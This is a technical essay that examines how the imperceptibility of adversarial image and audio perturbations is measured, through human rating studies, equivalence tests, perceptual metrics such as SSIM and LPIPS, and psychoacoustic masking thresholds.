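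The share of altered pictures mainly affects the cut-off. If half the pictures are altered, a viewer with a d′ of 1 who wants to be right as often as possible should set the cut-off midway between the two averages. The viewer then flags 69% of the altered pictures and 31% of the clean ones. If only one picture in ten is altered, calling a picture "altered" is usually a mistake, so the best cut-off is much higher. With the same eyesight, the viewer now flags just 4.5% of the altered pictures.

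Four out of five pictures in the Latent Transfer Attack test were altered, compared with half in the study by Fazlija and colleagues. The share is presumably tiny among photographs that people upload to a website, so detection rates from these studies don't apply there, though d′ might if the viewing conditions were similar.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Xu and colleagues tested their noise on 26 volunteers. For each of three budgets, the volunteers saw 30 pairs of face photographs side by side, each with one original and one altered copy. They had to say whether the first picture was perturbed, the second was, or both were the same. The test of single pictures in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* seems to give quite different results:

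| Budget | Picked the altered picture of a pair | Flagged an altered picture seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 27.4% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 42% |

Is a change of 8/255 visible, then? Neither column measures that directly.

In the paired test, "both are the same" was always a wrong answer. A volunteer who saw no difference would score 0% by saying so and about 50% by always guessing a picture. Xu and colleagues report only the overall error rate, so we can't tell how often unsure volunteers guessed. At 8/255, if everyone who was unsure answered "same", volunteers could tell which picture was altered in 60.8% of cases. If everyone who was unsure guessed, the figure is about 22%, because they would guess right in half of the remaining 78% of cases. At 16/255, the range is 77% to 88%.

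For the single pictures, d′ depends on the false alarm rate. At 8/255, d′ would be 0 if viewers flagged clean pictures as often as perturbed ones, and about 1 if they flagged only 5% of the clean pictures.

Detection theory can estimate how much of the gap comes from the task. It predicts that someone who has to pick the altered picture of a pair will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The predictions for the people who judged single pictures depend on their false alarms:

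| False alarms (assumed) | Predicted score on pairs, 8/255 | Predicted score on pairs, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 85% |
| 10% | 68% | 78% |
| 20% | 57% | 67% |

Xu and colleagues' volunteers scored 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. These scores don't contradict the other study's results. At 8/255, the change of task could easily explain the whole gap between the studies. At 16/255, it explains most of the gap if false alarms were rare, and rather less otherwise. The rest has several possible causes, because the formula ignores the answer "same" and the studies used different pictures and attacks.

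Xu and colleagues conclude that people could not see noise of 4/255, because the volunteers' score of 35% is close to the 33% that random choices among three answers would produce. But the same score would result if volunteers recognised the altered picture in 35% of cases and answered "same" in all the others. Xu and colleagues also convert the score to −0.39 on a scale from Thurstone's model of paired comparisons and take the negative sign as confirmation. Zero on that scale corresponds to 50% correct, so −0.39 only restates the 35% score.

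Even if people really had performed at chance, the study would only have failed to find a difference.

### A definition that a rating study can test

To show that people don't perceive a change, one needs a test that can come out in favour of "no difference". Fazlija and colleagues built their definition around such a test. They studied unrestricted attacks, which ignore p-norms and instead recolour, sharpen or redraw parts of a picture. For an original x that the network labels correctly, the altered picture x′ has to meet three conditions:

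- the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x;
- the network gives x′ a different label;
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how real a picture looks, E is the average rating, and Δ is a tolerance.

Fazlija and colleagues use the last condition as their definition of imperceptibility. It makes the reading "not recognised as altered" precise, since the raters need not see the original. It also compares altered pictures with others from the same source, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet, the collection of web photographs they used, contains many old pictures with poor lighting and low resolution, so an altered picture may have these flaws too and still count as real.

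Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw a different random selection, in random order, with six attention checks mixed in. For each of six attacks, the study compared the average ratings of real and altered pictures. These averages cover many pictures, so the result applies to an attack as a whole and not to any single image.

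An ordinary significance test can't establish that the averages are equal. It can only provide evidence that they differ, and a study that is too small will usually find none. If real pictures score 0.3 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.25, the difference isn't significant, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from −0.1 to 0.7.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is larger than the tolerance, and is passed only if the data give enough evidence against it. Fazlija and colleagues used the two one-sided tests procedure with a tolerance of 0.2. One test has to rule out a gap of +0.2 or more and the other a gap of −0.2 or less, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval fits between −0.2 and +0.2.

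The imaginary study fails because its interval reaches 0.7. A larger study with a gap of 0.11 and a standard error of 0.05 has an interval from about 0.03 to 0.19, so it passes. That gap would also be significant in an ordinary test. Both results can be right, since a difference can be real and still lie within the tolerance.

### Six attacks outside the tolerance

Of 599 people invited, 346 completed the study and passed all the checks. They gave 17,300 ratings to real pictures and 17,300 to altered ones. Three of the six attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and NCF recolours each region from a library of realistic colours. The other three, DA, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

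The table gives the average ratings. The last column shows how GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the altered pictures on the same scale.

| Attack | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Gap | GPT-4o on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DA | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
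| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. Failing the test doesn't alone prove that people see a difference. But the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for every attack, so testing whether the gap is larger than 0.2 would give a p-value below 0.001 each time.

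A revised version of the paper adds a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for the smallest change that fools several other networks. Its altered pictures averaged −0.52 and the real ones 0.49, so it failed too. It fooled the network under test with only 108 of 2,966 pictures. Of the original six attacks, the least visible, AdvPP, succeeded with 8% of the pictures, and the most visible, NCF, succeeded with 92%.

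These failures are weaker evidence about attacks on ordinary networks, because Fazlija and colleagues chose to attack an adversarially trained network, one that had learned from perturbed pictures to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They suggest that fooling it may take coarser edits, and they note that the pictures in the attacks' own papers look less heavily altered. DiffAttack, which they abbreviate as DA, was the hardest attack to spot in *Latent Transfer Attack*, where participants called 57% of its pictures original. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, its pictures averaged −1.39. The instructions and the screening of participants also differed between the two studies, so the choice of network may not be the only reason for the different results.

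Real pictures from the same pool of photographs received an average rating of 1.03 when shown among NCF's garish recolourings, but only 0.59 among AdvPP's subtler changes. Participants also spent longer on each picture in the AdvPP experiment, about 8 seconds compared with about 6 in the NCF experiment. People seem to become suspicious of everything when alterations are hard to find, as we would expect if their cut-off shifts. The 0.44 difference in ratings is more than twice the tolerance, so an average rating means little unless the same people rated real pictures in the same session.

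### Where ±0.2 comes from

To choose the tolerance, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of the real pictures varied between groups. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. They rounded the largest deviation from that average up to 0.2, which gave a tolerance of ±0.2.

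This procedure measures how much the average fluctuates by chance. It does not measure how large a difference matters to a viewer or to someone who relies on the picture, and it has technical weaknesses as well:

- The range depends on the number of draws, because more draws turn up more extreme groups. The standard deviation across groups was only 0.036, so a thousand draws would probably have suggested a tolerance of about ±0.12.
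- The first experiment had 74 participants, so two random groups of 50 shared about 34 people on average. Groups of entirely new people would vary more.
- Larger groups fluctuate less. If the standard size were 200 participants instead of 50, the same method would lead to a stricter definition of "imperceptible", although nobody's eyesight had changed.

Statisticians developed the two one-sided tests procedure for comparing medicines. Regulators decide how much two versions of a drug may differ before the difference matters for patients. To set a similar limit for images, researchers would have to start with how the images are used. For content moderation, for example, they would have to decide how much more often a moderator could flag altered pictures than unaltered ones before the attack counted as detected.

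The choice hardly matters for the attacks in this study because they would all fail at any tolerance up to 1. It will matter once an attack comes close to the limit.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 47 of 50 people see no difference between real and altered pictures and give both an average of +1. The other three notice every alteration and rate all the altered pictures −2. The overall gap is 3 × 3/50 = 0.18, so the attack is imperceptible by the definition, even though 6% of viewers never miss it. (With only 50 participants, a gap this close to the limit would not pass the equivalence test. With a single sharp-eyed person the gap would be 0.06, and the attack probably would pass.)

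The few viewers who notice an alteration may be the ones who matter. If 6% of viewers notice every alteration and a platform has ten people check an altered picture, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

Averaging across pictures can also hide differences between attacks. An attack that is invisible in most photographs but obvious in one in twenty can have the same average visibility as one that makes every photograph look very slightly odd. An attacker who can discard the spoiled pictures would much prefer the first attack.

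The remedy is to report how results vary between viewers. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, which is enough to estimate each person's sensitivity (d′) roughly and state what share of viewers stays below a chosen level. Fazlija and colleagues compared average ratings by age, sex and time of day and found that altered pictures scored clearly lower in every group, but averages for large groups also do not reveal a few exceptional individuals.

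### Automatic stand-ins for human raters

By Fazlija and colleagues' estimate, testing one attack with people cost about $293, while having GPT-4o rate all 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o gave 96% of the real pictures a positive rating and gave 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DA a negative one. For ACA the share fell to 61%, and for AdvPP to 29%. GPT-4o therefore flagged the alterations that people found obvious and missed most of those from the attack that came closest to passing. This makes it useful for ruling out bad attacks cheaply, but not for declaring an attack imperceptible. (Newer models may do better, but they would need the same comparison with human ratings.)

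Conventional image-quality scores did worse. Fréchet distance compares two collections of pictures by the features a network extracts from them, and a lower value is supposed to mean more realistic ones. The distance was lowest for NCF, the attack people found easiest to spot.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 formulas and networks that compare each altered picture with its original. They calculated the rank correlation between each one's scores and people's ratings, which is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The most consistent score, TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DA, but no more than 0.14 for any of the other four attacks, and it was slightly negative for cAdv.

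Part of this weakness probably comes from the human data. NCF altered so many pictures successfully that each one shown received fewer than two ratings on average, and a score cannot correlate strongly with such noisy ratings. But a shortage of ratings doesn't explain why TOPIQ's correlation was only 0.10 for AdvPP, whose pictures received about ten ratings each.

*RAID* reports that average SSIM falls from 0.85 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.47 at 32/255, and rightly presents these figures only as measurements of distortion.

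### Measurements and choices

People who call imperceptibility subjective often run two things together. Viewers differ, and so do viewing conditions, but an experiment can measure both. It can estimate each person's d′ for a given attack, how widely these values are spread, and how they change when the original is available or the picture is twice as large. Someone who repeats the experiment with similar people and equipment should get similar numbers. Expert readers of medical scans can be tested in the same way as anyone else. (Such a test covers only what people report noticing, and changes that nobody reports can still shift people's choices.)

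Other parts of the definition depend on its purpose. Experiments cannot determine how heavily to weigh a false alarm, which viewing conditions to plan for, how large a gap in ratings to tolerate, or whose eyesight should set the limit.

Which viewer should define "imperceptible" depends on why the word is being used. Suppose that for some kind of noise the most acute viewer has a threshold of 3 brightness steps, the median viewer 7 and the least observant 15. Someone who adds protective noise to a family photograph and wants nobody to see it has to stay below 3. A company that wants its classifier to withstand everything a human reviewer might miss has to prepare for changes of up to 15, because the least observant reviewer may be on duty. With a limit of 7, based on the median viewer, some people would see the noise in the photograph, and the classifier could still fail on changes that some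 reviewers miss.

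## Perceptual metrics in place of pixel distance

A perceptual metric is a formula or trained network meant to score how different two images look to people. To define adversarial examples with one, researchers replace the condition ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the metric, x the original image and x′ the altered one. For this to work, the metric has to give equally visible changes about the same score, and researchers have to know the score at which changes become visible.

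### Brightness, contrast and structure

SSIM, which did badly in the panda experiment, usually works on greyscale copies of the two pictures and compares them one small window at a time. For each window it needs the average brightness μ and the standard deviation σ of each picture's pixels. It also needs their covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. Three factors compare the windows x and y:

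- brightness: (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
- structure: (σₓᵧ + C₂/2) / (σₓσᵧ + C₂/2)

Each factor is 1 when the windows agree. SSIM multiplies the three factors and averages the result over all windows. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable in windows that are nearly black or nearly flat. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are normally 6.5 and 58.5.

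Take the two changes that no p-norm can tell apart, a uniform shift of +8 and a random mixture of +8 and −8. In windows with an average brightness of 128, the formula gives:

| Change | Clear sky (σ = 2) | Gravel (σ = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| every value raised by 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| each value raised or lowered by 8 at random | 0.51 | 0.98 |

SSIM therefore distinguishes grain from a slight brightening. It also reflects masking, since the same grain lowers the score far less in a busy area. But it compares the windows position by position, which is why the slightly rotated horse in Sharif and colleagues' study scored so low. The greyscale version also does not detect changes of hue that leave the grey values unchanged.

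### Colour difference

Equal steps in red, green and blue are not equally visible. Colour scientists therefore convert each pixel to CIELAB, a set of three coordinates for lightness (L), green to red (a) and blue to yellow (b). The distance between two colours is then

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²).

A later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects the places where this distance disagrees with people's judgments. It works with differences in lightness (ΔL′), colourfulness (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′) and divides each by a weight S that depends on the colours:

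ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R·(ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

The last term mainly corrects errors among blues.

Unlike most metrics, this one comes with visibility thresholds. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual ones: people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely between 1 and 2, and notice it at a glance between 2 and 10. Above 10, they see different colours. The formula is awkward to optimise, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) went back to plain CIELAB distance.

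According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) added CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation and a wrong answer at the same time. Their perturbations had larger p-norms but stayed imperceptible, and they fooled networks with higher confidence. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared a second colour-based attack, PerC-AL, with the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. PerC-AL produced a smaller total colour difference (90.6 compared with 152.5) but scored higher for changes to coarse, low-frequency content (1.59 compared with 0.67). Reducing one kind of visible change may therefore increase another.

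The thresholds also apply only to pairs of colours, not to whole pictures. Attackers typically combine the pixels' differences with a 2-norm, and the thresholds don't apply to the resulting total. A total of 90 can mean a difference of 0.4 at every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture, which is well below the visible range. It can also mean a difference of 9 at 100 pixels, which people would probably see if the pixels formed a patch. Because the total doesn't depend on where the pixels are, it can't account for masking.

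### Comparing what a network computes

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It uses the activations of a trained image network, meaning the numbers that the network's inner layers compute on the way to an answer. At each position in the picture, a layer has one such number per channel, and each channel responds to a different pattern. The calculation has four steps:

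1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations of several layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, square the results and add them.
4. Average over positions, then add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ)‖²,

where l runs over layers, h and v over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations for the two pictures, and wₗ holds the channel weights.

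The weights come from human choices. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, JPEG compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. Zhang, Isola and colleagues kept the network itself fixed and fitted only these weights, 1,472 of them for the VGG network.

People sometimes disagree on such choices, so a typical person would match the others' answers only 73.9% of the time. SSIM matched 63.1% and the 2-norm 63.2%. Three networks trained to classify images matched 67.0% to 68.9% without any weights fitted to human choices, closing about half the gap between SSIM and people. On the output of real image-processing programs, such as sharpeners and colourisers, fitting weights to human choices added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

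### A budget in LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned this distance into a threat model. They start from an ideal: a true perceptual distance d*, and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell two images apart. Nobody can compute d*, so they substitute LPIPS. An altered image x′ is a "neural perceptual adversarial example" if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε,

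where y is the correct label and φ(x) is the list of all scaled activations, with each layer divided by the square root of its number of positions. They leave out the weights fitted to human choices. Their distance is the square root of the original formula with all weights set to 1, so their budget of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 there. An LPIPS budget means little unless the paper also states the version and the network.

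Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), looks for the x′ that maximises

M(x′) − λ·max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ − ε).

M is the margin by which the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong label exceeds its score for the right one. The second term is zero within the budget and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is still outside the budget. A second attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), takes repeated steps of a fixed LPIPS size and moves the image back within the budget whenever it leaves.

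To test whether LPIPS matches perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. For altered pairs, each attack had a small, a medium and a large budget, and the share called different was:

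| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| shifting pixels (StAdv) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between these shares and LPIPS distances from the network AlexNet, and conclude that the LPIPS threat model closely matches the perceptual one. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it says little about single pictures. The last two rows are less favourable. With the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of one attack's changes and 27% of the other's, and they noticed LPA at 0.25 more often than PPGD at 0.5. (An attack need not use up its budget, so PPGD's images may have been somewhat closer to the originals.)

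### Attacks the network had not seen

Adversarial training usually protects a network only against the kind of change it trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on perturbations within an LPIPS budget instead, and then attacked them in five other ways. These are the percentages of ImageNet-100 pictures that each network still labelled correctly, with the medium budgets from the human study:

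| Trained against | Unaltered | Infinity-norm | Shifted pixels | Recolouring | All five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| infinity-norm | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2-norm | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

A picture counts under "all five" only if none of the attacks succeeds on it. The two attacks without their own columns use the 2-norm and changes to JPEG compression. By that measure, LPIPS training more than doubled the best previous result without using any of the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that LPIPS assigns similar distances to different kinds of change, so one moderate budget covers them all, whereas a p-norm budget would have to be huge.

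The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. A network trained directly on the worst of the test attacks withstood all of them on 21.4% of images and labelled 84.0% of unaltered images correctly. One version of LPIPS training reached 21.9% and 82.4% in about a quarter of the training time. Another withstood all the attacks on 27.8% of images, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%.

The last column of the table suggests that LPIPS does not solve the problem. The LPIPS-trained network resisted many attacks it had not seen in training, but LPA still fooled it on nearly every picture while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

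These results date from 2020, but p-norm budgets are still common. *RAID*, from 2025, limits its attacks by the infinity-norm. The metrics that Fazlija and colleagues tested, also in 2025, matched human ratings poorly.

### Who measures the distance?

Adversarial examples exist because networks respond to pictures differently from people. LPIPS measures the distance between pictures with the same general kind of network, so its measurements may also fail to match what people see when a picture is adversarially perturbed.

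The circularity is clearest when the attacked network also measures the distance, an option that Laidlaw and colleagues call self-bounded, because the network's own flaws then affect which of its failures count. Suppose a network's answer depends only on φ(x). If two pictures look quite different to people but have the same φ, their distance is zero and the network gives them the same label, so there is no failure under the definition. If an invisible perturbation moves φ a long way, the network may well change its answer, but the perturbation is outside the budget and doesn't count.

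Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much the choice of network for measuring distance matters. They attacked one LPIPS-trained network with LPA twice, computing distances once with the network itself and once with AlexNet. AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large, so they chose budgets meant to be comparable. The network's accuracy was 53.8% under the attack that used its own distances and 2.4% under the one that used AlexNet's. (With another method of pulling images back inside the budget, the figures were 39.6% and 4.2%.) They therefore used AlexNet for their main evaluations.

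Using an outside network avoids the direct circularity, but an attacker can still optimise against it. Two pictures may be close by the metric but look different, or far apart but look much the same. The second error happened in the panda experiment, where attack noise that barely changed how the picture looked moved it far in the feature space of Inception V3.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, attacked models that give a single picture a quality score. Writing q for the quality model and D for a metric that compares a picture with its original x₀, they searched for the picture x that maximises

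−D(x, x₀) + λ(q(x) − q(x₀))².

In the paper, the last term is people's average rating of the original, which q(x₀) can replace if the two are close. A larger λ puts more weight on causing a large error in the score and less on staying close to the original. The researchers made a series of pictures with different values of λ and asked people whether each looked identical to its original. A picture counted as below the just-noticeable difference (JND) if participants failed to distinguish it from its original 75% of the time. Of the pictures below the JND, the researchers kept the one whose quality score had changed most.

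All four quality models tested gave badly wrong scores to pictures whose changes were below the just-noticeable difference (JND). A picture that caused errors in one model did not cause them in the others, which suggests that each model had its own flaws. Dropping D and maximising only the predicted quality produced "enhanced" pictures with higher scores but annoying distortions.

These models rate a picture without comparing it to its original, so the experiment doesn't measure how easy it is to fool SSIM or LPIPS, which were options for D. But Zhang, Li and colleagues did not trust D as a measure of what people could see either. They warn that pictures at the same distance from an original may differ drastically in quality. They also warn that models built to predict JNDs have only been tried on simple changes such as compression and may have adversarial examples of their own.

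An older method, maximum differentiation, looks for such failures directly. It holds one metric's score constant and searches for the pictures that score best and worst on another metric. People then compare the two pictures. If the pictures differ obviously, the first metric's equal scores are wrong, and if they look equally good, the second metric is wrong.

A mathematical guarantee can rule out only some of these failures. One can build a network so that the distance between two pictures' features never exceeds the distance between the pictures themselves, that is, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂. Adding a perturbation δ to one picture then changes the feature distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. This prevents an attacker from driving two nearly identical pictures far apart, but two very different pictures can still score as close, because a metric that returns zero for every pair also satisfies the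 inequality. The guarantee also relies on the 2-norm, whose mismatch with perception was the reason for wanting another metric.

### Ordinary distortions and worst cases

LPIPS is based on human judgments of blur, noise, compression and similar flaws in photographs. An attacker searches among millions of possible changes for one that fools the model, and when LPIPS sets the limit, the search favours changes that are more visible than their LPIPS scores suggest. A metric can therefore be accurate for almost every ordinary distortion and still underestimate how visible an attacker's changes are.

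Zhang, Isola and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem without any attacker, when fitting their metric more closely to one set of distortions made it less general. Training the entire network on the human choices, rather than only the channel weights, improved its predictions of choices about their own distortions but worsened its predictions for the output of real image-processing programs.

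Zhang, Isola and colleagues used patches of 64 × 64 pixels partly to keep the picture's meaning from influencing people's judgments. A small change to a mouth or an eye can matter a great deal in a portrait, but judgments of isolated patches give little information about such effects.

*Demiguise Attack* compared perturbations limited by an LPIPS-type distance, by SSIM, and by a score based on squared pixel error. It reports that people could spot the noise under the SSIM and squared-error limits but not under the LPIPS-type one. When the classifier was given only the LPIPS-type perturbation, without the photograph, it chose the label of the original or the adversarial image around 80% of the time, far more often than it did for perturbations from a 2-norm attack.

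### A ranking is not a threshold

Suppose a metric assigns the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to increasing amounts of noise in a photograph of the sky, and does the same for a photograph of gravel. People first notice the noise at 0.2 in the sky and at 0.4 in the gravel. The metric ranks the noise correctly within each photograph, but a budget of 0.3 allows visible noise in the sky, and a budget of 0.1 rules out noise in the gravel that people can't see.

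Testing whether a metric can identify which of two copies is closer to an original cannot reveal this problem. Doubling all distances from the sky photograph, while leaving the others unchanged, would not alter which copy the metric rates as closer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues also tested LPIPS with "same or different" questions, but they scored how well each metric ordered the pairs from most to least confusable, which doesn't require a cut-off either. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold may depend on the picture, but they use one ε for all pictures.

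Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images specifically. They altered 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which made 360 pictures. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues then tested 15 image-quality formulas and three p-norms against the average ratings. LPIPS was not among them. These are some of the results, with the signs of the correlations dropped:

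| Measure | Correlation after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| 2-norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| 0-norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| infinity-norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that p-norms are unsuitable and that the quality formulas are a solid alternative. The infinity-norm did badly, but the numbers don't support the conclusion for the 2-norm. PSNR, one of the supposed alternatives, is just the 2-norm on another scale:

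PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² · n / ‖δ‖₂²),

where n is the number of values in the picture. All the pictures had the same size, so PSNR and the 2-norm put them in exactly opposite orders and have the same rank correlation. Only one of the 15 formulas, MAD, ranked the pictures better than the 2-norm did. SSIM ranked them slightly worse.

The 2-norm does well here, despite failing in the panda experiment, because Fezza and colleagues chose strengths from imperceptible to severe, and all six attacks follow the network's gradient. Almost any measure of total noise will rank such pictures well, since the strong attacks look far worse than the weak ones. The panda experiment instead compared very different kinds of change, each at the point where people first noticed it. A budget for imperceptibility has to work at that point, and a high correlation over the whole range from invisible to severe is weak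 evidence that it will.

In principle, the ratings could supply a threshold, since a 5 means "imperceptible", but it would apply only to side-by-side viewing of 12 photographs with these attacks. *RAID* treats SSIM only as a measure of distortion. It contains 216,000 altered images, and collecting 18 ratings per image would take almost 3.9 million judgments.

### Sound and the masking threshold

Researchers who attack speech recognition have a better starting point. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, and audio engineers have modelled this effect in detail because formats such as MP3 rely on it to discard what listeners can't hear. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used such a model to compute a threshold for every moment and frequency in a recording:

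1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the last, and compute the strength s(k) of each frequency k in the window.
2. Convert the strengths to decibels, p(k) = 10·log₁₀|s(k)/N|², with N = 2,048, and shift the scale so that the loudest frequency is at 96.
3. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest sound within half a Bark, a unit based on how finely the ear separates frequencies.
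4. For each masker, draw a curve that slopes down on both sides and marks how loud a neighbouring sound can be before it becomes audible.
5. Combine these curves with the threshold for hearing in silence. The result is the masking threshold θ(k).

The attack expresses the perturbation on the same decibel scale, as p_δ(k), and penalises only the part above the threshold θ(k), by averaging max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0) over all frequencies. If the threshold at some frequency is 50 decibels, the penalty at that frequency is 0 for a perturbation of 48 decibels and 3 for one of 53.

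Qin and colleagues found it hard to keep the perturbation below the masking threshold from the start, so they first look for one with a small infinity-norm that makes the speech recognition system transcribe a sentence of their choice. Then they remove the limit on the norm and push the perturbation below the threshold. The final perturbation may therefore carry a lot of energy where the speech masks it.

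Unlike LPIPS, the masking threshold depends on the recording itself and predicts whether a listener will hear a sound, not merely which of two sounds is more noticeable. The attack still weighs a penalty for exceeding the threshold against fooling the system, so some of the perturbation may end up above it. A listening test is still needed to determine whether people hear anything. Qin and colleagues report that their examples were effectively imperceptible in a human study and that every attack produced the chosen sentence.

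In another listening test, for *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners wrote down what they understood and rated the sound quality. The masking model greatly improved the quality, but that is a weaker result than listeners being unable to tell the adversarial recordings from the originals.

When an attack doesn't use a masking model, listeners can hear that a recording has changed without hearing different words. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports that listeners recognised 93.5% of the unaltered spoken commands and 92.0% of the altered ones, and nobody heard the command that the attacker had targeted. Yet 38.5% found the altered recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a test in which 25 people listened to each of six altered recordings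 and then picked the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, when guessing would produce about three. The paper concludes that the examples sound like mere noise and are "almost unnoticeable", but listeners can notice noise without recognising the hidden phrase.

Masking is also harder to exploit when a loudspeaker plays the recording in a room, because echoes change both the speech and the perturbation. Qin and colleagues made their examples work in simulated rooms by allowing a larger perturbation, and found that the more reliably an example worked, the easier it was to hear. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) includes the masking model and simulated echoes in the search from the beginning, instead of first finding a working attack and then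 making it quieter.

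## Photographs of unlike objects and of similar species

A perceptual metric or a masking model can at best predict whether people will notice a change, not whether the change alters the correct label, which depends on the classes. Turning a panda into a convincing truck requires altering a great many pixels, but a dot on each wing may be enough to turn one species of moth into another.

People can see a change between the just noticeable difference (JND) and the label-change distance, but they still give the image its old label. The gap between these two thresholds varies so much with the classes that one ε can't work for every dataset.

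### The customary budgets

Researchers commonly use these infinity-norm budgets:

| Images | Budget | Brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4/255 | 4 |

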